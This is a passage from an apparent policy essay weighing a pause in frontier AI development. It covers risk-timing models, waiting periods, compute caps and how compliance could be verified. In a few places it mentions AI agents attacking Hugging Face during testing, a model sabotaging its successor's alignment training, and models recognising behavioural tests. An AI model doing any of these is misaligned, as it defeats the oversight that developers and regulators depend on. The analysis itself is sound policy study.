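Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 170,000 people die every day, or 31 million in six months. A six-month pause would cause that many deaths only if AI were otherwise about to prevent all of them. The real number would be far lower, because new treatments still need trials and doctors, and because people could keep using existing models for medical research during a pause.

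The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for such benefits. In his simpler model, AI raises economic growth to a rate of g a year, and each year of using it carries a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. Using AI for another year is worthwhile if

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year each, so v is about 6. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the American average. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, δ × v is 6 per cent and AI is worth using. At 2 per cent it is 12 per cent, and society should switch AI off immediately. Jones made up both risks to show how much depends on them.

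As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. With an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, the best choice is then to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how much well-being can rise. At the same annual risk, the best choice is then to stop after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

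Jones's fuller model has a single risk, which people take once when they adopt AI. This is the highest risk worth taking:

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 per cent a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10 per cent a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth hardly justifies more risk. Longer lives can justify it because they add years of life, which extinction takes away. In the last row, AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. So the case for accepting large risks depends mainly on AI achieving medical advances much bigger than a few new drugs.

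Poorer people have more reason to hurry. With γ at 2, the average American should accept a risk of at most 1.7 per cent a year in return for 10 per cent growth, while someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 per cent. But the model only assumes that the growth reaches the poorer person, and no AI company can guarantee that it will.

Jones compares using AI with giving it up for good, whereas a pause only postpones the benefits. We can use his numbers to estimate roughly the harm from a delay. If growth rises from 2 to 10 per cent six months later than it could have, people will afterwards be about 4 per cent poorer than they would have been. Since a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that loss is as bad as an extra 0.7 per cent chance of extinction. The 31 million deaths are about 0.4 per cent of the world's population. A six-month pause would therefore be worthwhile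 if it lowered the chance of extinction by a little over one percentage point, even on extremely optimistic assumptions about what AI would otherwise have done in that time.

Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. He later found an error in his code, and the corrected version shows that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

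### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more inclined to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today can expect to live about another 40 years on average. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives a longer life on average if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

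Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate afterwards, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

He sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent, which corresponds to 40 remaining years, and m₁ at 0.07 per cent. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the rule is to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. The best length of wait depends on the initial risk and the speed of safety work.

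| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves so little that it is better to launch at once, even with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it is very fast, it finishes soon and the wait is short. The best wait also gets longer if people value the distant future less, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years.

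The death rate of 2.5 per cent makes delay look much more harmful than it is. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people now alive are young enough that few of them will die in the next few years. With 0.76 per cent in the formula, the rule is to launch at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19, and the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but 0.76 per cent is more accurate than 2.5 for short delays.

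Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse and a few years' delay hardly matters. He showed in 2003 that, on this view, very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. In the version of the new paper he posted online, he warns that anyone choosing a timeline would have to consider important factors that he leaves out. Häggström still called the position he found in the paper "abhorrent".

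Despite its reputation, the paper supports something close to keeping the option to pause. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In one version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy is then to launch after a series of passes and wait after failures. He notes that the tests, like the warnings in the invented example, help only if decision-makers respond to them.

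Pausing late works only if a company can safely contain a superhuman system while people study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so withholding a system from customers does not necessarily contain it. If AI systems are doing the research, a company may pass the best moment to pause before anyone recognises it.

The losses from delay are a weak objection to a short pause if the danger is extinction. On the rough estimate from Jones's figures, a six-month delay does about 1 per cent as much harm as extinction, and a pause would have to last almost five years to do 10 per cent as much. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent would therefore have reason to support a six-month pause if they believed it could bring that chance below 19 per cent. A pause can be much harder to justify for lesser dangers. Amodei estimates that a botnet controlled by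 AI might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a six-month delay made the world 4 per cent poorer, it would cost more than $4 trillion a year, so preventing one such attack would not be nearly enough to justify it.

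## Waiting periods, checkpoints and full stops

A six-month pause delays progress by six months only if it stops all progress, and few of the proposed slowdowns would. Most restrict a single step in building or deploying a model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on a company's inputs and methods, which slow the growth of capabilities, from longer waits before public release, which don't.

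### What a slowdown can restrict

| What it restricts | What triggers it | What lifts it | Who decides | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | A finished model with weak safeguards | Better safeguards | The company, or an agency that can block releases | Training and internal use |
| Internal use of a new model | The end of training | A satisfactory risk assessment | The company, or an agency | Tests of the new model, work with older ones |
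| AI's part in capability research | The end of training (for a waiting period) | The calendar | The company, or the law | Research by people and older models |
| Large training runs | A set capability level (for a checkpoint) | Evidence of stated safety properties | An agency | Small experiments, existing products |
| Total compute for research | A law or an agreement | A higher cap | An agency, with auditors | Research within the cap |
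| All improvement in capabilities | A government order | Rules for restarting, or nothing | Governments | Use of existing models |

A waiting period is simple to apply because it ends on a known date, but it takes no account of what testers find in the meantime. A checkpoint takes those findings into account, but somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough while the company presses for approval.

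Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the American government start with the simplest restriction and work towards harder ones. They write for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Their simplest option is a temporary stop on all improvement of frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running models for customers. Later, a company might have to keep 70 per cent of its compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Alternatively, the government could make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after training a model before using it for AI research.

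Their most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk, enforced through independent assessors. Their example is a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed just under that ceiling for a year would still run a risk of about 11 per cent.

### Amodei's five principles

The law that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026 would use several of these restrictions at once. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the wording. The five principles are:

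1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test and audit frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Companies give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
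4. A waiting period limits how soon a new model may help to improve later ones.
5. The government blocks training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three principles would let outsiders see what a company is doing and let the government stop a particular model, but they would not slow a company whose models kept passing. The waiting period would slow every company, including careful ones, and the fifth principle would slow those whose safety work had fallen behind.

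Covering training and internal use closes an important gap, because a rule about releases alone would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking a model, so that officials can't do it arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland supports the power to block but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He still prefers that power to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

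The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and states could go further. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Amodei names no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. It contrasts his outline with a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which became public in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The model would also have to pose an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The attack on Hugging Face, which NDTV Profit says caused little tangible damage, would probably not have met that test. The two documents therefore differ greatly in how serious the danger must be before the government can act.

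### Sixty days and fourteen

Amodei suggests a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, that an agency could lengthen substantially. During this period, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. The period would end without anyone having to show that the model was safe, although the government could still block the model under the second principle.

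Anthropic's voluntary waiting period lasts 14 days and applies to each model that advances the frontier. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the period over time.

Research goes on during a waiting period, so progress falls behind by less than the length of the wait. Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2 times as fast. In 60 days, researchers with the old model do 90 days' worth of work, when the new one would have let them do 120. They are 30 days' worth of work behind, and once they can use the new model they need 15 days to make it up. For a wait of W days,

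delay = W × (1 − old speed / new speed)

If the new model hardly speeds up research, the wait causes almost no delay. If a later model raised the speed of research from 2 to 6, the same 60-day wait would delay research by 40 days. The rule therefore delays research most when models improve in large jumps, which is also when people most need time to examine them.

These delays add up because each new model has to wait, which also limits how quickly the loop can repeat. If a model can't help to build its successor for 60 days, the loop can repeat at most six times a year, however fast the research becomes. A 14-day wait allows 26 repeats. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, the fifth doubling of software quality took a month and a half. If each doubling required help from a new model, a 60-day wait would make a doubling that fast impossible.

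Amodei had this effect in mind when he called the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods keep a nuclear chain reaction from running away by absorbing neutrons.

### Gould and Bostock's simulation

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait postpones artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postpones it by 37. The delays aren't longer mainly because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

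The 37-day delay is less than half the 84 days that Häggström estimated by assuming that research stopped during each wait. The simulation also suggests that the first days of a wait add more delay than later ones. The 14-day rule adds 2.6 days of delay for each day of the wait, compared with 2.1 for the 60-day rule. This is probably because, when progress is accelerating, much of the new model's advantage comes from the most recent weeks.

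Lifland, whose group built the model, reports similar results for milestones before superintelligence. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. In the model, Anthropic's postponement of a training run causes a delay of only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

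Lifland's estimates are medians of wide ranges. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. But Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could release four small upgrades, none of them significant, and get most of the benefit of a large one without waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, so that small gains add up.

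The agreement between the two sets of results is also weak confirmation, because both come from the same group's modelling. If AI speeds up research less than the group assumes, a waiting period will delay progress less, but there will also be less acceleration to restrain. If a company already spends two weeks testing an AI model before using it for research, a 14-day rule will add no delay.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals, in their current form, would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for in September. They are right about the waiting period, since 126 days is about a third of a year. But the simulation doesn't cover his fifth principle, and a checkpoint can hold up a model for as long as the evidence is missing.

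Amodei can also reply that the wait has a second purpose. He says even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. In the 60-day example, progress is delayed by only 15 days, but people have all 60 to examine the new model before it helps build its successor. In the earlier example of ten handovers, if 60 days of checking caught half of the serious faults, the chance of at least one getting through would fall from 18 to about 10 per cent. Lifland sees some value in even the 14-day version, partly because it lets a company practise.

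### Research that serves both purposes

Anthropic's rule forbids using the new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Fixing a security flaw in the company's network clearly falls outside this rule, and developing a more efficient pretraining method clearly falls under it, but much alignment research is harder to classify.

Suppose the new model finds and repairs broken programming tasks that teach models to cheat. That is alignment work, but the next model will also learn more about programming from the same amount of training. Similarly, a better way for weak supervisors to train strong models could teach a model to follow people's intentions on work they can't fully judge, and also make it better at that work. If interpretability researchers discovered why a model loses track of its instructions during long tasks, that would help people predict its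 mistakes and help the company build an agent that can work for longer.

Since the rule depends on what the research is "aimed" at, all three projects could be exempt if the researchers were mainly interested in safety. A stricter rule based on effects doesn't seem right either, because it would forbid all three, including repairing broken environments, which Amodei considers urgent.

A better rule could depend on when the company uses the results. The new model could look for faulty tasks from the first day, but the company could not train another frontier model on the repaired tasks until the wait was over. Evaluators could check dates more easily than motives. The rule would also delay some alignment improvements, but only by the length of the wait.

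Lifland and colleagues avoid the same problem in their compute rules by requiring a company to publish nearly all the code and results from the compute it sets aside for safety research. Auditors would then not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company has little reason to disguise a valuable training method as safety work if its rivals will soon read about it. The drawback is that a published safety result that also improves capabilities would help every developer improve them.

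For now, Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei writes that an evaluator could make that judgment, but does not say that anyone checks that the 14 days are observed or logs what the new model was used for. His remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" also applies to this rule.

The exemption would cause another problem even if everyone classified the work honestly. Lifland and colleagues want to keep new models out of AI research partly because a sufficiently capable one could sabotage the work, or train its successor to serve its own goals. It could do this most directly in alignment research. If the exemption lets a new model write its successor's alignment training on the first day, the wait does not protect against that danger. It would be safer to let people immediately test the new model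 and use it to look for security flaws, but keep it away from its successor's alignment training until they have examined it.

### Ball's objection

Dean Ball opposes banning AI-assisted AI research. He worried in Hyperdimensional earlier in November that fear of recursive self-improvement was leading to policies that treat an old and useful practice as a disease. Every frontier developer's safety strategy depends on increasingly capable AI to monitor other agents, strengthen security and help with interpretability and alignment research. Restricting the research that produces better AI would eventually leave this work with worse tools.

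He makes the same point about medicine, where the biological skills that could make a model dangerous are also essential to the biomedical progress he expects. Similarly, the software flaws a model finds were already there, and hostile states may already know about them. Rules that stop capabilities from growing in these fields would also stop the benefits.

The objection is convincing against an outright ban. By METR's central estimates, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7 in October, so without it a year's progress would take about 20 months. Models that are better at designing drugs or at catching misbehaviour in other AI systems would arrive later.

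A waiting period does much less harm of this kind. Doctors and biologists could use a new model as soon as the company released it, because the wait restricts only its use in improving AI, though they would get later models somewhat later. Safety researchers could even gain, since they would have the new model 60 days before capabilities researchers did. In the earlier formula for the gap, the wait lowers c, the speedup in capabilities research, without lowering s, the speedup in safety work. That advantage shrinks if the exemption for safety research is loose enough to help capabilities researchers too, and Ball himself notes that interpretability and alignment research can improve capabilities.

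His argument about medicine is a stronger objection to checkpoints. If regulators delayed a model because it was too capable in virology, they would also delay a tool for designing vaccines. A company could partly address this by giving the model to vetted laboratories first, as Anthropic did for software defenders with Mythos Preview. That doesn't help if the checkpoint prevents the company from training the model.

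Ball supports some regulation of frontier companies, such as embedded evaluators, disclosure of worrying incidents, strong cybersecurity and audits of safety practices, so he would probably accept much of Amodei's first three principles. The disagreement is about whether the government should slow AI-assisted research while people are still in control of it.

### Checkpoints or limits on compute

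Amodei prefers checkpoints. NDTV Profit reports that in September he also considered limiting training compute or the use of AI to improve AI, but thought such limits would be easier for companies to get round than tests of behaviour.

Lifland disagrees, and would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. In August he and his colleagues said their best guess at the ideal system was a risk ceiling enforced through independent assessors, though it needed more preparation. By December he was arguing that decisions based on safety cases shouldn't set the pace yet. The science of assessing risk isn't good enough to settle a dispute between a regulator and a company that has billions of dollars at stake.

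Supporters of compute limits and supporters of behavioural tests each have a good argument against the other's method. A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a company can do as much after a year with a third of the chips, so it could train a better model without exceeding the limit. Behavioural tests are of limited use if the model recognises them, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to. Auditors can already count chips, so until tests improve, a cap on compute looks like the better main restriction, provided regulators lower it as algorithms become more efficient. Lifland and colleagues propose adjusting their limits according to measurements of what the models can do.

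A cap may also reduce capability less than it appears to. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses a smaller share of its capability. Halving the compute removes one doubling, which accounts for much less than half of what a model can do.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer incentives to blocking research. The government would first define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Incentives would then encourage companies that cross that line to move resources from their riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They say this approach will be impossible without preparation now. Lifland and colleagues think the government could start slowing American companies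 today with very little setup. Both can be right, because ordering a stop takes little more than legal authority, while setting a sensible threshold requires measurements that don't yet exist. Governments that don't prepare would be left with the crudest methods, which supports premise 5, the claim that they should build the means to pause in advance.

### Full stops

A full stop avoids most disputes about thresholds while it lasts. Lifland and colleagues intend their version to last only until the government has rules that allow training to resume. Their group's longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would have the United States and China stop frontier development together for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent"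 AI, Common Dreams reports. A permanent ban wouldn't need rules for restarting, but it would still need a threshold, because regulators would have to decide in advance which systems would be too powerful for people to control.

A stop on new models would leave existing ones in use, as Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Semafor argues that today's capabilities could support years of innovation and economic growth, as long as companies build more data centres. A stop would therefore sacrifice much less, but the new data centres would leave companies with far more chips when it ended.

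### Overhang

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, cited overhang as one reason to oppose a moratorium in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that a pause would increase the chance of a "fast takeoff", a sudden and very large rise in capabilities, because the ingredients of progress would keep improving while nobody was allowed to use them in a larger model.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how large the jump could be: threefold annual growth in both compute for experiments and the efficiency of algorithms, and about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling of efficiency. Suppose that chips for large training runs multiply as fast as chips for experiments, and that doubling either chips or efficiency adds the same number of points. The first large run after a one-year stop would then bring this jump:

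| What stops for a year | Growth in effective compute by the end | Jump in score |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 9-fold | 14 points |
| Large training runs and research on algorithms | 3-fold | 7 points |
| Large training runs, research on algorithms and growth in chips | none | none |

Fourteen points is nearly the whole difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic made that gain over a series of models. After a stop, the same gain might come in a single model, leaving alignment researchers with no intermediate models to study and defenders with no weaker versions to practise against.

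Overhang also shortens the delay that a pause produces. Suppose a dangerous capability is 10 points away, which is a little over eight months at the usual pace. A one-year stop on large training runs postpones it to about the end of the stop, a delay of less than four months. If the capability is 20 points away, it would normally arrive after about 17 months, and the stop doesn't delay it at all, because the first run afterwards catches up with the old trend.

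The real jump would probably be smaller. Researchers can't fully test ideas for large models without training any, so algorithms would improve more slowly during a stop. Investors might also buy fewer chips if they didn't know when companies could use them for training, although demand for existing models would offset some of that. The year would still be useful if people spent it on safety work or repairing software. But a stop that covers only large training runs and ends all at once is a poor way to gain time.

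A gradual restart preserves most of the delay. If algorithms became three times as efficient during the stop, the first training run afterwards could use a third as much compute as the last one before the stop, which should produce a model of about the same ability. Regulators could then let effective compute rise by half every two months if each model passed its tests. Each step would add fewer than three points, and companies would take about 11 months to make the gain they could otherwise have made in one jump. The dangerous capability 10 points away would arrive about 11 months later than without the stop, compared with less than four months later if everyone restarted at full speed.

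Chips and ideas would keep accumulating during the restart, so the cap would have to stay in place after the stop had officially ended. Companies would have the hardware for a much larger training run and a strong commercial reason to start it. Requiring them to use most of their compute for customers, as Lifland and colleagues propose, would let them earn money from those chips in the meantime. But it would not stop a company from switching the chips to training if it thought a rival was about to do the same.

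## Why developers would have to slow together, and how they could check on each other

A company that suspects a rival of training in secret has a good reason to restart its own training, even if both would rather slow down. Better checking can remove that suspicion, but only if it is likely enough to catch cheating that a company would expect to lose by trying it.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or continue. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first. Higher is better.

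| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B slows down, developer A scores 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing down. If B continues, A scores 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and score 1 each, although they would each have scored 3 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

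Promises alone don't help, because each side would still gain by breaking them. Suppose that, with probability d, A discovers B's secret training early enough to restart its own and bring both scores back to 1. B can then expect 4 − 3d from cheating. If d is above one third, that is less than the 3 B gets for keeping the agreement, so checks that miss more than half of all cheating could be good enough.

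The checks have to catch more cheating when a company has more to gain by continuing alone. Rodriguez points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but the same pause could put it several months behind a rival whose AI does all its research. If that raised the score for continuing alone from 4 to 6, the checks would have to catch 60 per cent of cheating instead of a third. False alarms also raise the requirement, because they make honesty less rewarding. With the original scores, if the checks wrongly accused an honest company a quarter of the time and each false accusation restarted the race, they would have to catch half of all cheating.

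### Anthropic's conditional pledge

In June, Anthropic wrote that if there were a reliable way to check, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company with the scores in the table would not slow down, because it would gain most by continuing after the others had stopped. If the statement is sincere, Anthropic must prefer slowing down with the others to racing ahead alone.

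Suppose Anthropic scores only 2 for racing ahead alone. It should then slow down if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Anthropic no longer needs checks to deter it from cheating, but it still needs them to be confident that B will slow down. That confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If there are five, and each is independently 85 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is 44 per cent. A company that wanted a joint slowdown might keep racing because it feared that others would.

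The pledge is also vague. Anthropic did not name the other developers or say what checks would satisfy it. It acknowledged that a credible pause needs agreed rules on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Until those rules exist, nobody can show that Anthropic has broken the pledge.

Anthropic's view that a lone pause mainly changes who leads is mostly right about a long pause. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for six, the frontier doesn't advance for three months, until the second company catches up and takes the lead. A company pausing alone can therefore delay the frontier only by about the length of its lead. Anthropic's six-week postponement in November would fit within a lead of a few months, and UA.News's *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during it. A short pause can also make rivals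 more confident that the company would keep to a joint agreement.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the US government could control frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while, if export controls and good security preserved the American lead. American companies would still need the government's help to slow down together. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between them are "legally challenging".

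### What inspectors would have to check

A data centre is harder to inspect than a missile silo because it can switch between serving customers and training a model on the same chips. Inspectors can detect cheating by finding one forbidden training run, but to verify compliance they have to show that there isn't one anywhere, including on military systems. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) mentions that the Pentagon agreed in May to put AI from eight technology companies on its classified networks, where foreign inspectors would have the most difficulty getting access.

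In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: making sure monitored chips keep to the rules, new chips go only to monitored sites, and no existing chips stay hidden. They think the first two are technically manageable. As dangerous models take less compute to train, they expect the third to become impossible before the others. They don't assess whether governments would agree to any of it.

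| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre accounting | Who owns chips, and how much of their time is unexplained | Smuggled or undeclared chips | Sales records exist; trusted audits of workloads need development |
| Satellites | Data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | Usable now |
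| Power records | Large, constant electricity use | Sites with their own generators, and the purpose of the computing | Usable now if utilities cooperate |
| Reporting by the chips | Their location and how much computing they do | Old chips, and chips that someone has tampered with | Years away |
| Inspections | The number of chips at a site and, with enough access, their use | Sites that inspectors don't know about | Usable now if the host agrees |
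| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know, including plans | Small, loyal teams | Usable now, better with rewards and protection |

### Accounting for chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. The chips needed for a frontier training run are much less decentralised than AI research, which, as the Fudan researchers point out, involves too many start-ups and universities, thousands of them, for a pause to cover everyone.

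Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but located only 15 per cent of them. It looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it would still miss about a million chips.

At a known site, the owner can keep a record of what the chips did. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs and check that there wasn't enough time left over for a forbidden one. For example, Nvidia's H100, a common unit for comparing AI chips, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. A run of 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would then take about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million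 chip-hours a month, so the owner would have to account for a little over 90 per cent of those hours to rule out such a run within the month. If a cheat could spread the run over six months, the owner would have to account for more than 98 per cent.

Scher and Thiergart warn that the reruns require a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets, which doesn't exist yet. They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the site. The slow connections would be enough for answering customers in text but not for a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the company's code.

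Governments could start checking on AI chips without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Some of these are already established practice. The checks would help enforce American export controls now and provide experience for an international agreement later.

### Satellites and power records

Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment without anybody's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it usually has an array of cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. One automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. Koopmanschap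 and Barten point out that the 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a single study using public images, so intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records also have limits as evidence, because smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the American government has identified use power steadily day and night, as data centres do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training.

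Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. How much that matters depends on the agreement's training limit. The four detailed proposals they compare would ban training runs above 10^24, 10^25 or, in two cases, 10^27 operations. At 40 per cent of full speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would do about 3 × 10^25 operations in three months, enough to break the two lower limits. It would need almost eight years to reach 10^27, but a site ten times as large would need less than ten months.

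Better algorithms reduce this protection. If their efficiency triples every year, after three years the smaller site could train a model as good as today's 10^27-operation model in three and a half months. The parties would have to lower the agreement's limit to keep up, and inspectors would then be looking for sites they couldn't tell apart from supermarkets in satellite images.

### Chips that report on themselves

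A chip could show roughly where it is by replying to servers at known locations, because signals take longer to travel greater distances. It could also count its own operations and stop when it reached a set limit. One design that Ansari describes would add thousands of small security circuits to each chip, which would take up less than 1 per cent of its area.

The H100 already counts its operations, but its designers intended the counters for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's own software. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could also make the chip appear to be somewhere else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and other researchers, considers current AI chips unlikely to withstand such attacks by a state. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18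 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so an agreement made next year would have to work without them.

Software can also guess from a chip's power use and network traffic whether it is training a model. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to disguise their work. Even with honest operators, a 5 per cent error rate would mean about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 permitted jobs.

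### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspections can start with existing technology. Inspectors can visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. For undeclared sites, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections anywhere in a member country at short notice, and the country can't refuse. No country has used that power, so nobody knows how well it would work against a determined state.

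Whistleblowers can report things that no instrument would detect, such as an order to disguise a training run. Scher takes as a template the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An international version could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

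Automation would make whistleblowing a less reliable way to detect secret projects, because a project might need only 20 people if AI did most of the research. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, someone would almost certainly report it within a year, but with 20 the chance is only 18 per cent.

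### Checking how AI is used in research

Limits on research would be harder to check than limits on training compute, because research can use much less hardware. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. That is less than a thousandth of what satellites can reliably detect. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and that limits on human researchers will lose much of their effect once AI can do the research.

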